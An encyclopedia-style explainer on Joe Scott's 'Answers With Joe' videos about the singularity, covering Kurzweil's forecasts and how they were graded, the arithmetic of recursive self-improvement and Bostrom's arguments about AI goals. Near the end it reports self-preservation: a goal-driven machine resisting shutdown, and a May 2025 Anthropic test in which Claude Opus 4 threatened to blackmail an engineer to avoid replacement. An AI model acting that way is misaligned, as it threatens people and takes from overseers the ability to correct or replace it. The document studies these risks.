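# Joe Scott's Answers With Joe videos on the singularity and superintelligence

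## Joe Scott, his channel and the ideas he explains

Joe Scott is an American YouTuber whose series *Answers With Joe* explains science, technology and history to a general audience. His background is in advertising and screenwriting, not research. A few episodes cover artificial intelligence (AI) and the technological singularity, a predicted point when machine intelligence makes change too fast or too deep to foresee. The two most relevant are an episode on the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, and a long episode on AI from May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT.

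Joe Scott's channel had 905 videos and 2.3 million subscribers in April 2025, according to *Joe Scott YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page from vidIQ, which sells tools to YouTubers.

### From screenplays to science videos

Scott graduated in media arts from the University of North Texas in 1998 and wanted to write films. *The North Texan*, the university's magazine, dates his screenplay *Ocean Front Property* to 2004, while a biography on the podcast site Podbean dates the film to 2005. He also tried stand-up comedy. His day job was copywriting, which he did for twelve years at *The Dallas Morning News*, according to Liron Segev's *The Journey to 470,000 YouTube Subscribers*.

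Scott began making YouTube vlogs (video diaries) to promote the film and found that he enjoyed vlogging for its own sake. TheTVDB's *Answers with Joe* (2023), an entry in a user-edited episode database, dates his first video to 13 October 2006 and lists eleven videos for 2006 and 2007 together, none for 2008 and one for 2009. Scott told Colleen Bement, who interviewed him for her site Nerd Alert News, that he would get frustrated, quit and start again. Eventually he set himself a rule of posting something every Monday, even if it was only a check-in shot on his phone.

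Scott's early answers were jokes. Friends sent him questions on Facebook, and he answered seven or eight in each video, taking the comedy vlogger Ze Frank as his model. Real answers got more of a response, so he moved to one question at a time. He turned to science partly by accident. In 2015 he had just read an article about the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen a sign of anyone else in so large and old a universe), and he made a video about it to answer a question about aliens. YouTube's algorithm happened to favor the video. The new viewers asked about science and the future, and he told Bement that he became a science communicator by answering them.

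The channel grew quickly after that. He passed 100,000 subscribers in February 2018 and half a million by the fall of 2019, when his most-watched video was about how long a severed head stays conscious. Most of the AI episodes that can be dated are from 2017, when he was still emphasizing the futurism his new audience wanted.

### How he chooses and researches a subject

Viewers send Scott about twenty suggestions a day. He told Bement that choosing among them is "mostly a gut thing". He gives some weight to which kinds of video have attracted many viewers in the past, but he also picks subjects that interest him and will probably do less well. He also considers whether he has a particular take, since he sees no point in repeating what other people, "usually much smarter than me", have already covered.

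He is vaguer about his research. He says that some videos are easy to write and others are hard, and that a small team now does some of the research. He mentions no outside expert who checks his scripts, and he doesn't claim to be an expert himself. In the description of his long AI episode, *Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us?*, Scott (2023) tells viewers that the subject has many angles, that he took it on as best he could, and that it "almost broke" him.

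Answers With Joe's *The Dark Side Of The Singularity* shows his working method more clearly. The text, about 600 words on the blogging site Steemit, accompanies a 2017 episode about automation. Scott takes his main figure, that 30% of jobs will go within ten years, from a BBC report published a few weeks earlier. His account of the state of self-driving cars comes from *Fully Charged*, another YouTube show, whose presenters had ridden in a Nissan prototype. He takes the forecast that car ownership will be outdated in ten years from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a well-known optimist about technology. All of this is second-hand, and he names no study.

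Scott can be imprecise with numbers. He puts transportation at 25% of American jobs, without giving a source, and then calls that a quarter of the population, which is a much larger number. His certainty also varies. In the Steemit text, the 30% of jobs "are going to go away", but in the description of a follow-up episode about two weeks later, economists warn that they "could". This is not unusual for a weekly show made by a few people, but figures from his videos need checking against their original sources, and a title such as "Craziest Predictions" may reflect what gets clicks more than what he believes.

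### The episodes on AI and the singularity

Scott also runs a podcast, *Conversations With Joe*, which for long stretches carried the audio of his videos. Its release dates, listed on its Play Podcasts and Winamp pages, can be used to date most of the episodes about the singularity or risks from AI. The last date in the table is that of the YouTube video itself.

| Date | Episode | Length | Subject |
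|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2017, again 26 September 2017 | The Dark Side of the Singularity | 14 and 16 minutes | Automation, AI and the loss of jobs |
| 31 May 2017 | How To Survive The Future | 6 minutes | How to prepare for that loss |
| 14 September 2017 | Ray Kurzweil's Craziest Predictions About The Future | 15 minutes | Kurzweil's forecasts for the next fifty years |
| 6 September 2021 | The Future of War | 23 minutes | New weapons, among them drones with AI pilots |
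| 29 May 2023 | Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us? | Over 24 minutes | Chatbots, image generators, how they work and what they threaten |

A podcast episode's date gives only the latest day the matching video could have appeared. Scott released twenty podcast episodes in September 2017, eighteen of them audio from his videos. He was making about one video a week that year, so he was clearing a backlog. The Kurzweil video was therefore online by 14 September 2017 and may be months older. The first date for *The Dark Side of the Singularity*, 15 May 2017, is probably more accurate because it was a Monday, his regular day for new videos.

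Four more episodes from 2017 cover related subjects, though Scott does not mention the singularity or the dangers of AI in their descriptions. On 20 July he interviewed Isaac Arthur, who runs a futurism channel, in an episode with artificial intelligence in the title. On 12 October he interviewed the architect Greg Porter about AI in design. The 6 September episode covers technologies that might sustain Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years. The 27 September episode is about the Matryoshka brain, a hypothetical computer built from the solar system and powered by the sun.

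The table may be incomplete. The podcast had only two new episodes between mid-June 2018 and late July 2020, while TheTVDB lists 100 videos for 2019 alone, so a video on AI from those years could easily be missing from the podcast lists, as could any video after May 2023. In the Steemit text, Scott also says that "we talk a lot on this channel" about exponential growth, artificial intelligence and the singularity, which suggests that he had covered them before mid-2017.

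There is no full transcript for any of the five videos. The Steemit text comes closest, but it is a shortened version at best, since a presenter speaks about 2,000 words in fourteen minutes. The evidence for the 2023 video is Scott's description, a list of chapters and viewers' comments. For the other three, there is only a title and a few lines of description. His arguments in the videos can be described only as far as this evidence allows.

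### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

The 2023 video has a chapter of more than four minutes titled "Three Levels of AI", but Scott does not name the levels in the chapter list. Writers for a general audience usually use the same three, and an influential version comes from Wait But Why (2015), the blog of the American writer Tim Urban.

Narrow AI is competent at one task or a limited range of tasks. Urban's examples are playing chess and working out driving routes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain.

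Urban's wording is stricter than this. His AGI is at least as capable as a human "across the board", and his superintelligence is far smarter than any human, also across the board. A machine that proves new theorems but struggles with an easy visual puzzle could count as AGI under the looser definition, which says "most" rather than "all", but it would not meet Urban's.

The usual explanation of how a machine might get from the second level to the third is recursive self-improvement. Suppose that engineers build an AI slightly better than they are at designing AI. It designs a successor that is better still, and that successor builds the next one, with no people involved after the first step. Whether the process then speeds up or stalls depends on how much each generation gains in skill compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

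### Three meanings of "singularity"

When a reader asked about the singularity in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, the physicist and software designer Wolfram (2016) answered, "I think different people mean different things by it." People use the word for at least three ideas, each of which could be true without the others.

*Accelerating change* is the one people most associate with Kurzweil, who holds that information technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next (he calls this the law of accelerating returns). It is a claim about a long trend, and charts of computing power per dollar are the natural evidence for it. It doesn't require machines to design anything, since human engineers could keep the trend going by themselves.

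The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. Wolfram, who met Good, believes Good invented the phrase. Recursive self-improvement would cause an explosion if the gains outran the difficulties. The explosion could not go on forever, but an encyclopedia-style explainer on the blog of intuitivefred888 (2019) gives the usual reply that enormous change could come before anyone reaches the upper limits set by physics and the theory of computation. Wolfram is less inclined to believe in a "super" kind of intelligence at all, because he thinks a great many systems, not only brains, are equivalent in the computing they can do.

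The third idea is a *limit to prediction*. If minds greater than ours take over the course of events, people today have no good way to work out what those minds will do. The best-known source of this idea is the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In the abstract of *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." The limit concerns what forecasters can know, so it would hold even if the machines arrived slowly.

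The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means something stronger than any of the three. A quantity that doubles every T years follows the formula I(t) = I₀ · 2^(t/T). It becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date on the curve is special. For a literal singularity, the doubling time must shrink to zero by some fixed date. Suppose an AI's first redesign takes two years and doubles its ability, and each later redesign doubles it again in half the time of the one before. The times add up as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. If t is the number of years since the start, the ability at each redesign is 4/(4 − t) times the original, which becomes infinite at year four.

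A literal singularity, in which growth reaches infinity on a particular date, is a very strong assumption. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting anything like it. Almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially for long, and even growth that does need not reach infinity. (The curve 2^(t²) overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date.) An exponential chart, however steep, therefore cannot supply a date for the singularity. The forecaster has to add something else, such as an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and then see when the curve reaches that level.

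Kurzweil uses "singularity" in different senses. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a merger between human and machine intelligence, which is arguably a fourth meaning. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about his book *The Singularity Is Near* on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see beyond. This is close to Vinge's sense. In the publisher's summary of a later Kurzweil book, superintelligent AI arrives in the 2030s, and the Singularity comes later, when human brains are connected to it.

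Scott's *The Dark Side of the Singularity* fits the accelerating-change view of the singularity. He opens the Steemit text with the horse, which people relied on for transport for thousands of years and which, by his account, the car replaced in thirteen. He then discusses self-driving cars, lost jobs and a basic income. The text doesn't describe machines designing better machines, and he thinks people can see the future he describes coming and prepare for it.

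## How he presents Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Scott introduces Kurzweil by his track record. In the Play Podcasts description of the video's audio version, he writes that "Ray Kurzweil's predictions have an 86% success rate" and calls what Kurzweil sees in the next fifty years "mind-blowing". In the YouTube description, Scott dates the singularity to 2045, defines it as the point when "all things are possible", and links to two of Kurzweil's books. Without a transcript, it is unclear which predictions the fifteen-minute video covers or whether Scott doubts any of them.

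These few lines are admiring. Scott raises no objection to the predictions, and Kurzweil's success rate gives viewers a reason to take them seriously, although "craziest" in the title could be a jibe.

The claims are easier to judge than the tone. Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on the law of accelerating returns.

### A century with 20,000 years in it

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a feedback loop. People use their best tools to make better ones, so each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Successful technologies also attract more money, which speeds up progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but engineers then switch to another and the growth continues. He calls each method a paradigm and counts five in computing since 1890: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors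 and integrated circuits.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing.

The sum is easy to redo. Call the starting rate one year of progress per calendar year, and let it double every ten years. If each decade runs at the rate it started with, the first decade holds 10 years of progress, the next 20, the next 40, and the tenth 5,120. The century's total is

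10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10 × 1,023 = 10,230 years.

If each decade's progress is calculated at the decade's final rate, every term is twice as large and the total is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800.

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century fits the most generous way of counting. The same method produces his claim that a hundred years of progress will take only 25 (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100), while a smooth rise would need 30. This does little to weaken his argument, since even 10,000 years of progress in a century would be astonishing. His claim that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last doesn't depend on the counting method, because ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024.

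The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is the doubling, because progress has no agreed unit. He looks at the time between major steps, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but someone has to decide which steps count. For example, he writes that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the entire nineteenth. A historian could reasonably disagree, citing railways, the telegraph, anesthesia and the germ theory of disease, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

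Kurzweil used this arithmetic to predict that self-replicating machines built at the scale of molecules would exist by about 2026, but they have not arrived. He recalls a Nobel laureate saying they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted the laureate's estimate of how much progress they required, but replied that a century's worth would take 25 calendar years.

### Whether the trend in computing continues

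Computing is much better evidence, since anyone can measure calculations per second per dollar. In 2024 Kurzweil told the American radio program Science Friday that, adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold gain. The two figures actually give 19 quadrillion, but either number means about 55 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half.

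In the summary of his 2017 episode on Moore's law, Scott writes that the trend has slowed in recent years. He blames heat and quantum tunneling (electrons leaking through barriers only a few atoms thick), and lists seven technologies that might take over, from graphene processors to computers made of DNA. This is the same reasoning as Kurzweil's about paradigms, whether or not Scott got it from him.

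Five past successes are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a sixth. Demand alone isn't enough. For example, airlines want faster planes, yet airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil would reply that a plane is not an information technology. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) limits the law to information technologies, because storing or computing a bit takes almost no resources, which leaves engineers enormous room for improvement. He dismisses critics who point out that razors went from two blades to four and then ask where the eight-blade razors are.

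That distinction is reasonable, but it weakens his claim about the 20,000 years, which was supposed to cover technology in general. Housing, energy and transport are not mostly information. He also allows that other fields could join later. He argues that medicine has just become an information technology, and says that razors are not one "(yet)". If a field comes under the law only once it starts to grow exponentially, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the law.

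Kurzweil's description of the computing trend has changed too. In 2001 he stressed that his chart curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time had shrunk from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by then. On Science Friday he called it a straight line, which would mean a constant doubling time. He may have been speaking loosely, but the two trends would differ greatly over several decades.

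Computing power also doesn't produce intelligence by itself. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he estimated a machine would need about a trillion calculations per second to do what people can do. At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, that costs about $7.40. By his numbers, hardware stopped being the main obstacle years ago, so a date such as 2029 must also depend on a judgment about software.

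### Who worked out the 86%

The 86% figure comes from Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions. In October 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he means that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The 86% includes those 12, and without them his score is 78%.

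Neither of Scott's descriptions mentions who did the grading, or that the grading covers one book's predictions for a single year. He may have found the number through Peter Diamandis, whom he quotes in another 2017 episode, but this is a guess. Diamandis repeats the number in the full title of a 2026 post, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. He is not a neutral judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that he and Kurzweil set up Singularity University, which sold courses on exponential technology.

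Kurzweil graded his predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and marked this correct partly because of iPods clipped to sleeves and a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and argued that multi-core processors would soon push the number past twelve. The total number of predictions also depends on how he divides the book. IEEE Spectrum reproduces another of his self-assessments, in which he counts 108 predictions and rates 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

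For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172. A second group graded the predictions separately through Youtopia, a volunteering site.

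In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked for volunteers to grade 105 statements. He sent the statements out in random order, and 34 people returned their ratings.

| Graders | Year predicted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
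| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

"Right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The remaining predictions were partially correct or undecided.

Kurzweil had answered earlier critics in 2010 by accusing them of picking out his few misses. That reply doesn't work against Armstrong, who had volunteers grade the whole list. Readers who commented on Armstrong's post made better objections. They said that volunteers may grade too harshly because they don't know a technology already exists, and that a vague prediction's author will read it more kindly than a stranger would.

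Other objections count against Kurzweil. Many of his predictions are about computing power and tend to come true or fail together, so the 172 statements are not independent tests. Some are also close to trivial. One volunteer marked as false the statement that "intelligent roads are in use" and marked as true the statement that local roads were still mostly conventional, and wondered why the second should earn a point.

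Differences in how people read the predictions could explain part of the gap between 86% and 42%, but probably not all of it. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, who checked the 2009 predictions for *Forbes*, also found most of them wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that computers would have brought continued economic expansion by 2009, which was a year of deep recession. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems fair. Being right about 30% or 40% of the time is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, although nobody has graded another forecaster in the same way.

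The result for 2019 matters most for Scott's video because he uses Kurzweil's record on ten-year forecasts to introduce forecasts for the next fifty years, and Kurzweil did noticeably worse on twenty-year forecasts. Scott could not have known this in 2017, but Armstrong's earlier results had been online for four years.

A commenter who had graded some of the predictions wrote under Armstrong's post that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. Carbon nanotube chips, which he expected by 2019, were nowhere close to arriving, while speech recognition and machine translation had arrived roughly on time.

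### "All things are possible"

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He calls it "neither utopian nor dystopian". The central change he predicts is that people will merge with machines, adding machine intelligence to their brains until no distinction remains between the two. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said that the non-biological part of this hybrid intelligence will come to predominate, and that this is "basically what we mean by the singularity".

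Scott's "all things are possible" is rosier than Kurzweil's prediction and leaves out the merger of humans and machines. He may well discuss the merger in the video, since he was familiar enough with the subject to put cyborgs in the title of his interview with Isaac Arthur that July. But the description alone doesn't make clear whether people, machines, or some combination of the two will be able to do all these things. That question is central for Kurzweil, who is confident about the outcome largely because he expects the superior intelligence to be an extension of human civilization.

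Kurzweil also accepts that some things will stay impossible. In 2010 he wrote that physics sets very distant limits on computing, which he expected civilization to reach late in this century. In the 2005 book he says that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. In fairness to Scott, Kurzweil invites this kind of summary, because in the same book he predicts that technology will reproduce essentially all the magic in *Harry Potter* within a few decades, except perhaps time travel.

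### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil's other famous date is 2029, by which he expects human-level AI (AGI). He has held to that prediction since 1999, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview about his latest book. On Science Friday, he said that other experts used to think AGI was a century or more away and that "everybody" now agrees with him. That is an exaggeration, but their estimates have moved a long way toward his.

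Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is less fixed than the year itself. In 2010 he described it as a computer passing the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. He and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had bet $20,000 on it in 2002. A machine could pass for human in conversation and still fall short of people in many kinds of work, so Kurzweil could win the bet before AGI arrives. He had also argued in advance that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

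Diamandis wrote in early 2026 that anyone who had used the latest models would know that Kurzweil's 2029 prediction was on track. This is only his impression, and he calls Kurzweil his mentor. But other experts' estimates are now much closer to Kurzweil's, so 2029 no longer looks like one of his crazier predictions.

Kurzweil's 2045 prediction is harder to assess because the date depends on how large an increase in intelligence he requires. He told WNYC that by then people and machines together will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said "many millions fold". On a curve that doubles every year and a half, a threshold a hundred times lower would be reached ten years earlier. Diamandis uses 2045 for a different event, when AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins to improve itself, which doesn't require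 people to merge with machines.

Kurzweil's own version of the singularity, which he forecasts for 2045, requires devices that work inside healthy people's brains. In a talk from March 2025, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* on the site LifeArchitect, he said that people will be able to connect their brains directly to the cloud in the 2030s. His forecast for 2029 is mainly about software, where his record is better. The 2045 forecast also depends on hardware and biology, and his predictions about those have usually been too early.

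## Self-improving AI and the risk from superintelligence

Kurzweil isn't very worried about superintelligence, largely because he expects people to become part of it. If machines overtake people without merging with them, a lot depends on the machines' goals. The problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than people does what people want is called the control problem or, more often now, alignment.

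Scott's longest treatment of AI is the video of 29 May 2023, *Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us?* Scott divides it into these chapters:

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI's Second-Tower Moment | 0:00 | 3:48 |
| Tangent Cam | 3:48 | 1:31 |
| Three Levels of AI | 5:19 | 4:27 |
| Generative AI | 9:46 | 2:34 |
| How LLMs Work | 12:20 | 6:50 |
| Alpaca | 19:10 | 2:14 |
| Nebula Extra: Testing AI So You Don't Have To | 21:24 | 2:54 |
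| Immediate Threats | 24:18 | Not listed |

Scott spends more than a quarter of the first 24 minutes on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Self-improvement and the control problem do not appear in any of these chapter titles, though he may have covered both under the three levels.

The description is mostly about the present. Scott uses the word "explosion" to describe the surge in news about AI. He thinks chatbots and image generators have permanently changed the landscape, "especially for content creation", which is his own field.

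Viewers' comments give a few more hints. Two viewers quote a line, apparently from the video, that clients who want to replace creative workers with AI will first have to describe accurately what they want. Another begins "Speaking of the legal repercussions" and describes a lawyer who filed a brief, written by ChatGPT, that cited five invented cases. Others worry about illustrators' livelihoods, false accusations of cheating at university, corporate power and warfare. In about twenty comments, nobody mentions an AI that improves itself or escapes human control. That is weak evidence about the video, because people tend to comment on what affects them. One viewer liked how the room darkens whenever Scott discusses a possible bad outcome, so he probably raises dangers at several points.

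### Whom he cites on the risk

Scott names no experts in the description of the 2023 video. He doesn't mention Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), or Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose warnings about AI had been in the news since 2014.

Scott doesn't mention Tim Urban's essays on Wait But Why either. The chapter title doesn't show that he borrowed the three levels from Urban, because they are so common.

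Unlike Scott's video, some explainers disclose where their argument comes from and who helped shape it. Rational Animations' 2025 video *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* goes from today's chatbots to AI far smarter than all of humanity combined. Rational Animations says it adapted the script from *The Compendium* and revised it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI. Viewers can therefore look up the argument and see that ControlAI has a cause to promote.

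### How fast a machine could improve itself

In the self-improvement argument, an AI that matches people at designing AI sets off a chain of redesigns that ends in an intelligence explosion.

In Wait But Why, Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees below people and many steps above us. A machine might need years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours once it is two steps above us. At ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second.

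The key premise is that the redesigns get faster. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them are finished within two years, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. More generally, if each redesign takes r times as long as the one before it and r is less than 1, they all finish within 1/(1 − r) years. If r is 1 or more, the total time grows without limit and there is no explosion.

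If every redesign also doubles the machine's ability, ten of them make it about a thousand times more capable and twenty make it a million times more capable. The waiting times differ enormously:

| Each redesign takes | Ten redesigns | Twenty redesigns | All redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years | 8.8 years | 10 years |
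| The same time as the last | 10 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 10% more time than the last | 15.9 years | 57.3 years | No limit |

It would be hard to tell from the first few redesigns which row is right. Three redesigns take 2.7 years if each is 10% quicker than the last and 3.3 years if each is 10% slower, a difference of about seven months. The ratio could also change from one redesign to the next. Even in the bottom row, where there is no explosion, the machine becomes a thousand times more capable in sixteen years.

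Urban reports the doubters' reply that each advance in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the one before, which would cancel out the acceleration. He doesn't try to settle the matter, but he cites a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Most of the experts therefore thought that superintelligence would come, but few thought the rapid climb Urban describes was likely.

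Wait But Why's date of 2060 for superintelligence is based on the same survey. The median expert gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2040. Urban guessed that this expert would also give even odds to superintelligence following within twenty years, so he added twenty years to 2040. He says the result is only a rough estimate. The experts surveyed also attended AI conferences, at least one of which was devoted to AGI, and people who attend such conferences are more likely than most to expect AGI.

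### Harder ideas and slow experiments

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the doubters' case in detail in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is a very strong claim that needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that it takes about eighteen times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it did in the early 1970s. He also points out that more computing power doesn't bring a matching gain in performance. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in playing strength. Physical limits, such as the size of a transistor, will eventually hinder further progress.

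The best reply to the point about ideas is that AIs that do research don't have to be hired. If engineers make an AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, and all the copies can work on the next improvement.

Thorstad's own example can be used to argue against him here. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed only about a fifth of a doubling in researchers to stay on schedule. If the workforce had doubled with every doubling of the transistor count, each step would have taken a little under 60% of the time of the one before, which is close to the top row of the table. But the calculation assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast and that designing intelligence is like shrinking transistors,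 and neither assumption is certain.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose AI researchers spend 90% of their time thinking and writing code and 10% waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI does the thinking and coding instantly, research becomes only ten times faster. Urban imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and gets through a decade's thought in five minutes. But if the machine has to test an idea by training a new system, and the training takes a month, it still has to wait a month for the result.

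Defenders can answer that smarter researchers would need fewer experiments, and that research ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Both points are reasonable, but defenders who rely on the second are no longer claiming that progress will keep accelerating. Thorstad's objections leave an intelligence explosion possible, but they show that it doesn't follow from human-level AI alone. A popular account that goes straight from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion leaves out the hardest step.

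### AI research by AI in 2026

Self-improvement was still mostly a thought experiment when Scott made his video. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (January 2026), a post on a skeptics' site, summarizes a well-known forecast by a group of AI experts that ends with human extinction. In the forecast, an imaginary company called OpenBrain builds Agent 0, an AI for writing computer code. The company uses Agent 0 to speed up its own AI development, gets six months ahead of its competitors, and then uses Agent 0 to build Agent 1.

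The start of that story has already happened, as AI now helps to build better AI. By December 2026, it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

The amount of code that AI writes doesn't show whether the process is speeding up, because a company could hand all of its programming to AI and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. To find out, someone would have to measure whether the time between comparable advances is shrinking, and then separate AI's contribution from that of extra money and chips.

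### Capable machines with the wrong goal

Bostrom's argument doesn't need an explosion. It applies to any machine that is much more capable than people, however slowly they get there.

In a clip from the AI Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom describes intelligence as something like the ability to solve complex problems, learn from experience, plan and reason. A system could use those abilities for almost any purpose, good, bad or pointless. Bostrom therefore concludes that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so becoming smarter would not by itself make a machine kinder. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.

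He then observes that very different goals call for some of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would benefit from more computers, and from the money and electricity to run them. Being switched off would stop its work, so it would have a reason to prevent that even if it neither hated people nor feared death. A machine whose goal was to cure a disease or run a factory would have similar reasons. If its goal also left out something that people care about, and it was capable enough to get its way, people could lose control of their future.

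Urban insists in Wait But Why that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom's argument relies on the more modest view that we can predict some of its behavior, even if we can't predict its exact actions. Similarly, an amateur playing a chess champion can't predict her moves, but can predict that she won't give away her queen for nothing.

Urban also describes Bostrom's distinction between machines with different amounts of freedom. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues a broad goal in the world and decides for itself how to do so. Even an oracle would benefit from more computers if its goal is to answer as accurately as possible, so limiting a machine's job helps only if people can also limit what it does to get the job done.

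The objection I find most natural to raise on a critic's behalf is about where goals come from.

Most conceivable goals would be dangerous, but that is weak evidence about the goals real systems end up with, because engineers don't pick goals at random. They train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful.

The reply is that engineers reward behavior and can't install a goal directly. Several different goals can produce the same good behavior during training but lead to different behavior later. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, discusses this problem. The episode's introduction describes AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted" and raises the question of how much we can learn about them from human evolution. Evolution favored people who had many descendants, but it gave them a desire for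 sex, among other things, and they later invented contraception.

The analogy has limits, since evolution had no engineers to inspect the results and correct them. There is some direct evidence on shutdown, though. In a talk segment in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Cal Newport discusses whether an AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being turned off. The incident comes from a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 read invented emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to expose him. The result shows that a system trained to be helpful can still resist replacement, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

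### Immediate and distant dangers

Very little of either argument appears in what survives of Scott's videos. He mentions the three levels of AI and, in his 2017 text on automation, accelerating change. Neither that text nor the 2023 description includes the step from human-level AI to self-improvement, or Bostrom's points about goals, resources and shutdown. Scott may have covered some of this in the videos themselves.

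The dangers he clearly covers are nearer-term. In 2017 he discussed lost jobs, in 2021 he discussed drones with AI pilots, and his 2023 video has a chapter called "Immediate Threats". One viewer said the 2023 video was half an hour long, which would leave about six minutes for that chapter and the sponsor's message.

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who doubted that the singularity was coming, gave much the same list (Boden, 2017). She warned about weapons that might choose their own targets, the loss of privacy and the displacement of skilled workers. Like Scott in the same year, she raised the idea of a universal income, but she added that tax revenue would have to be high enough to pay for it. She also worried that machines would replace human contact, and gave the example of a caller passed from one automated phone menu to another.

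Boden concentrated on such things because she didn't expect the distant danger to arrive. Scott's reason is unknown, though he may have thought superintelligence unlikely, or thought that discussing it would help his viewers less than advice about chatbots. His video came out on 29 May 2023, the day before the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
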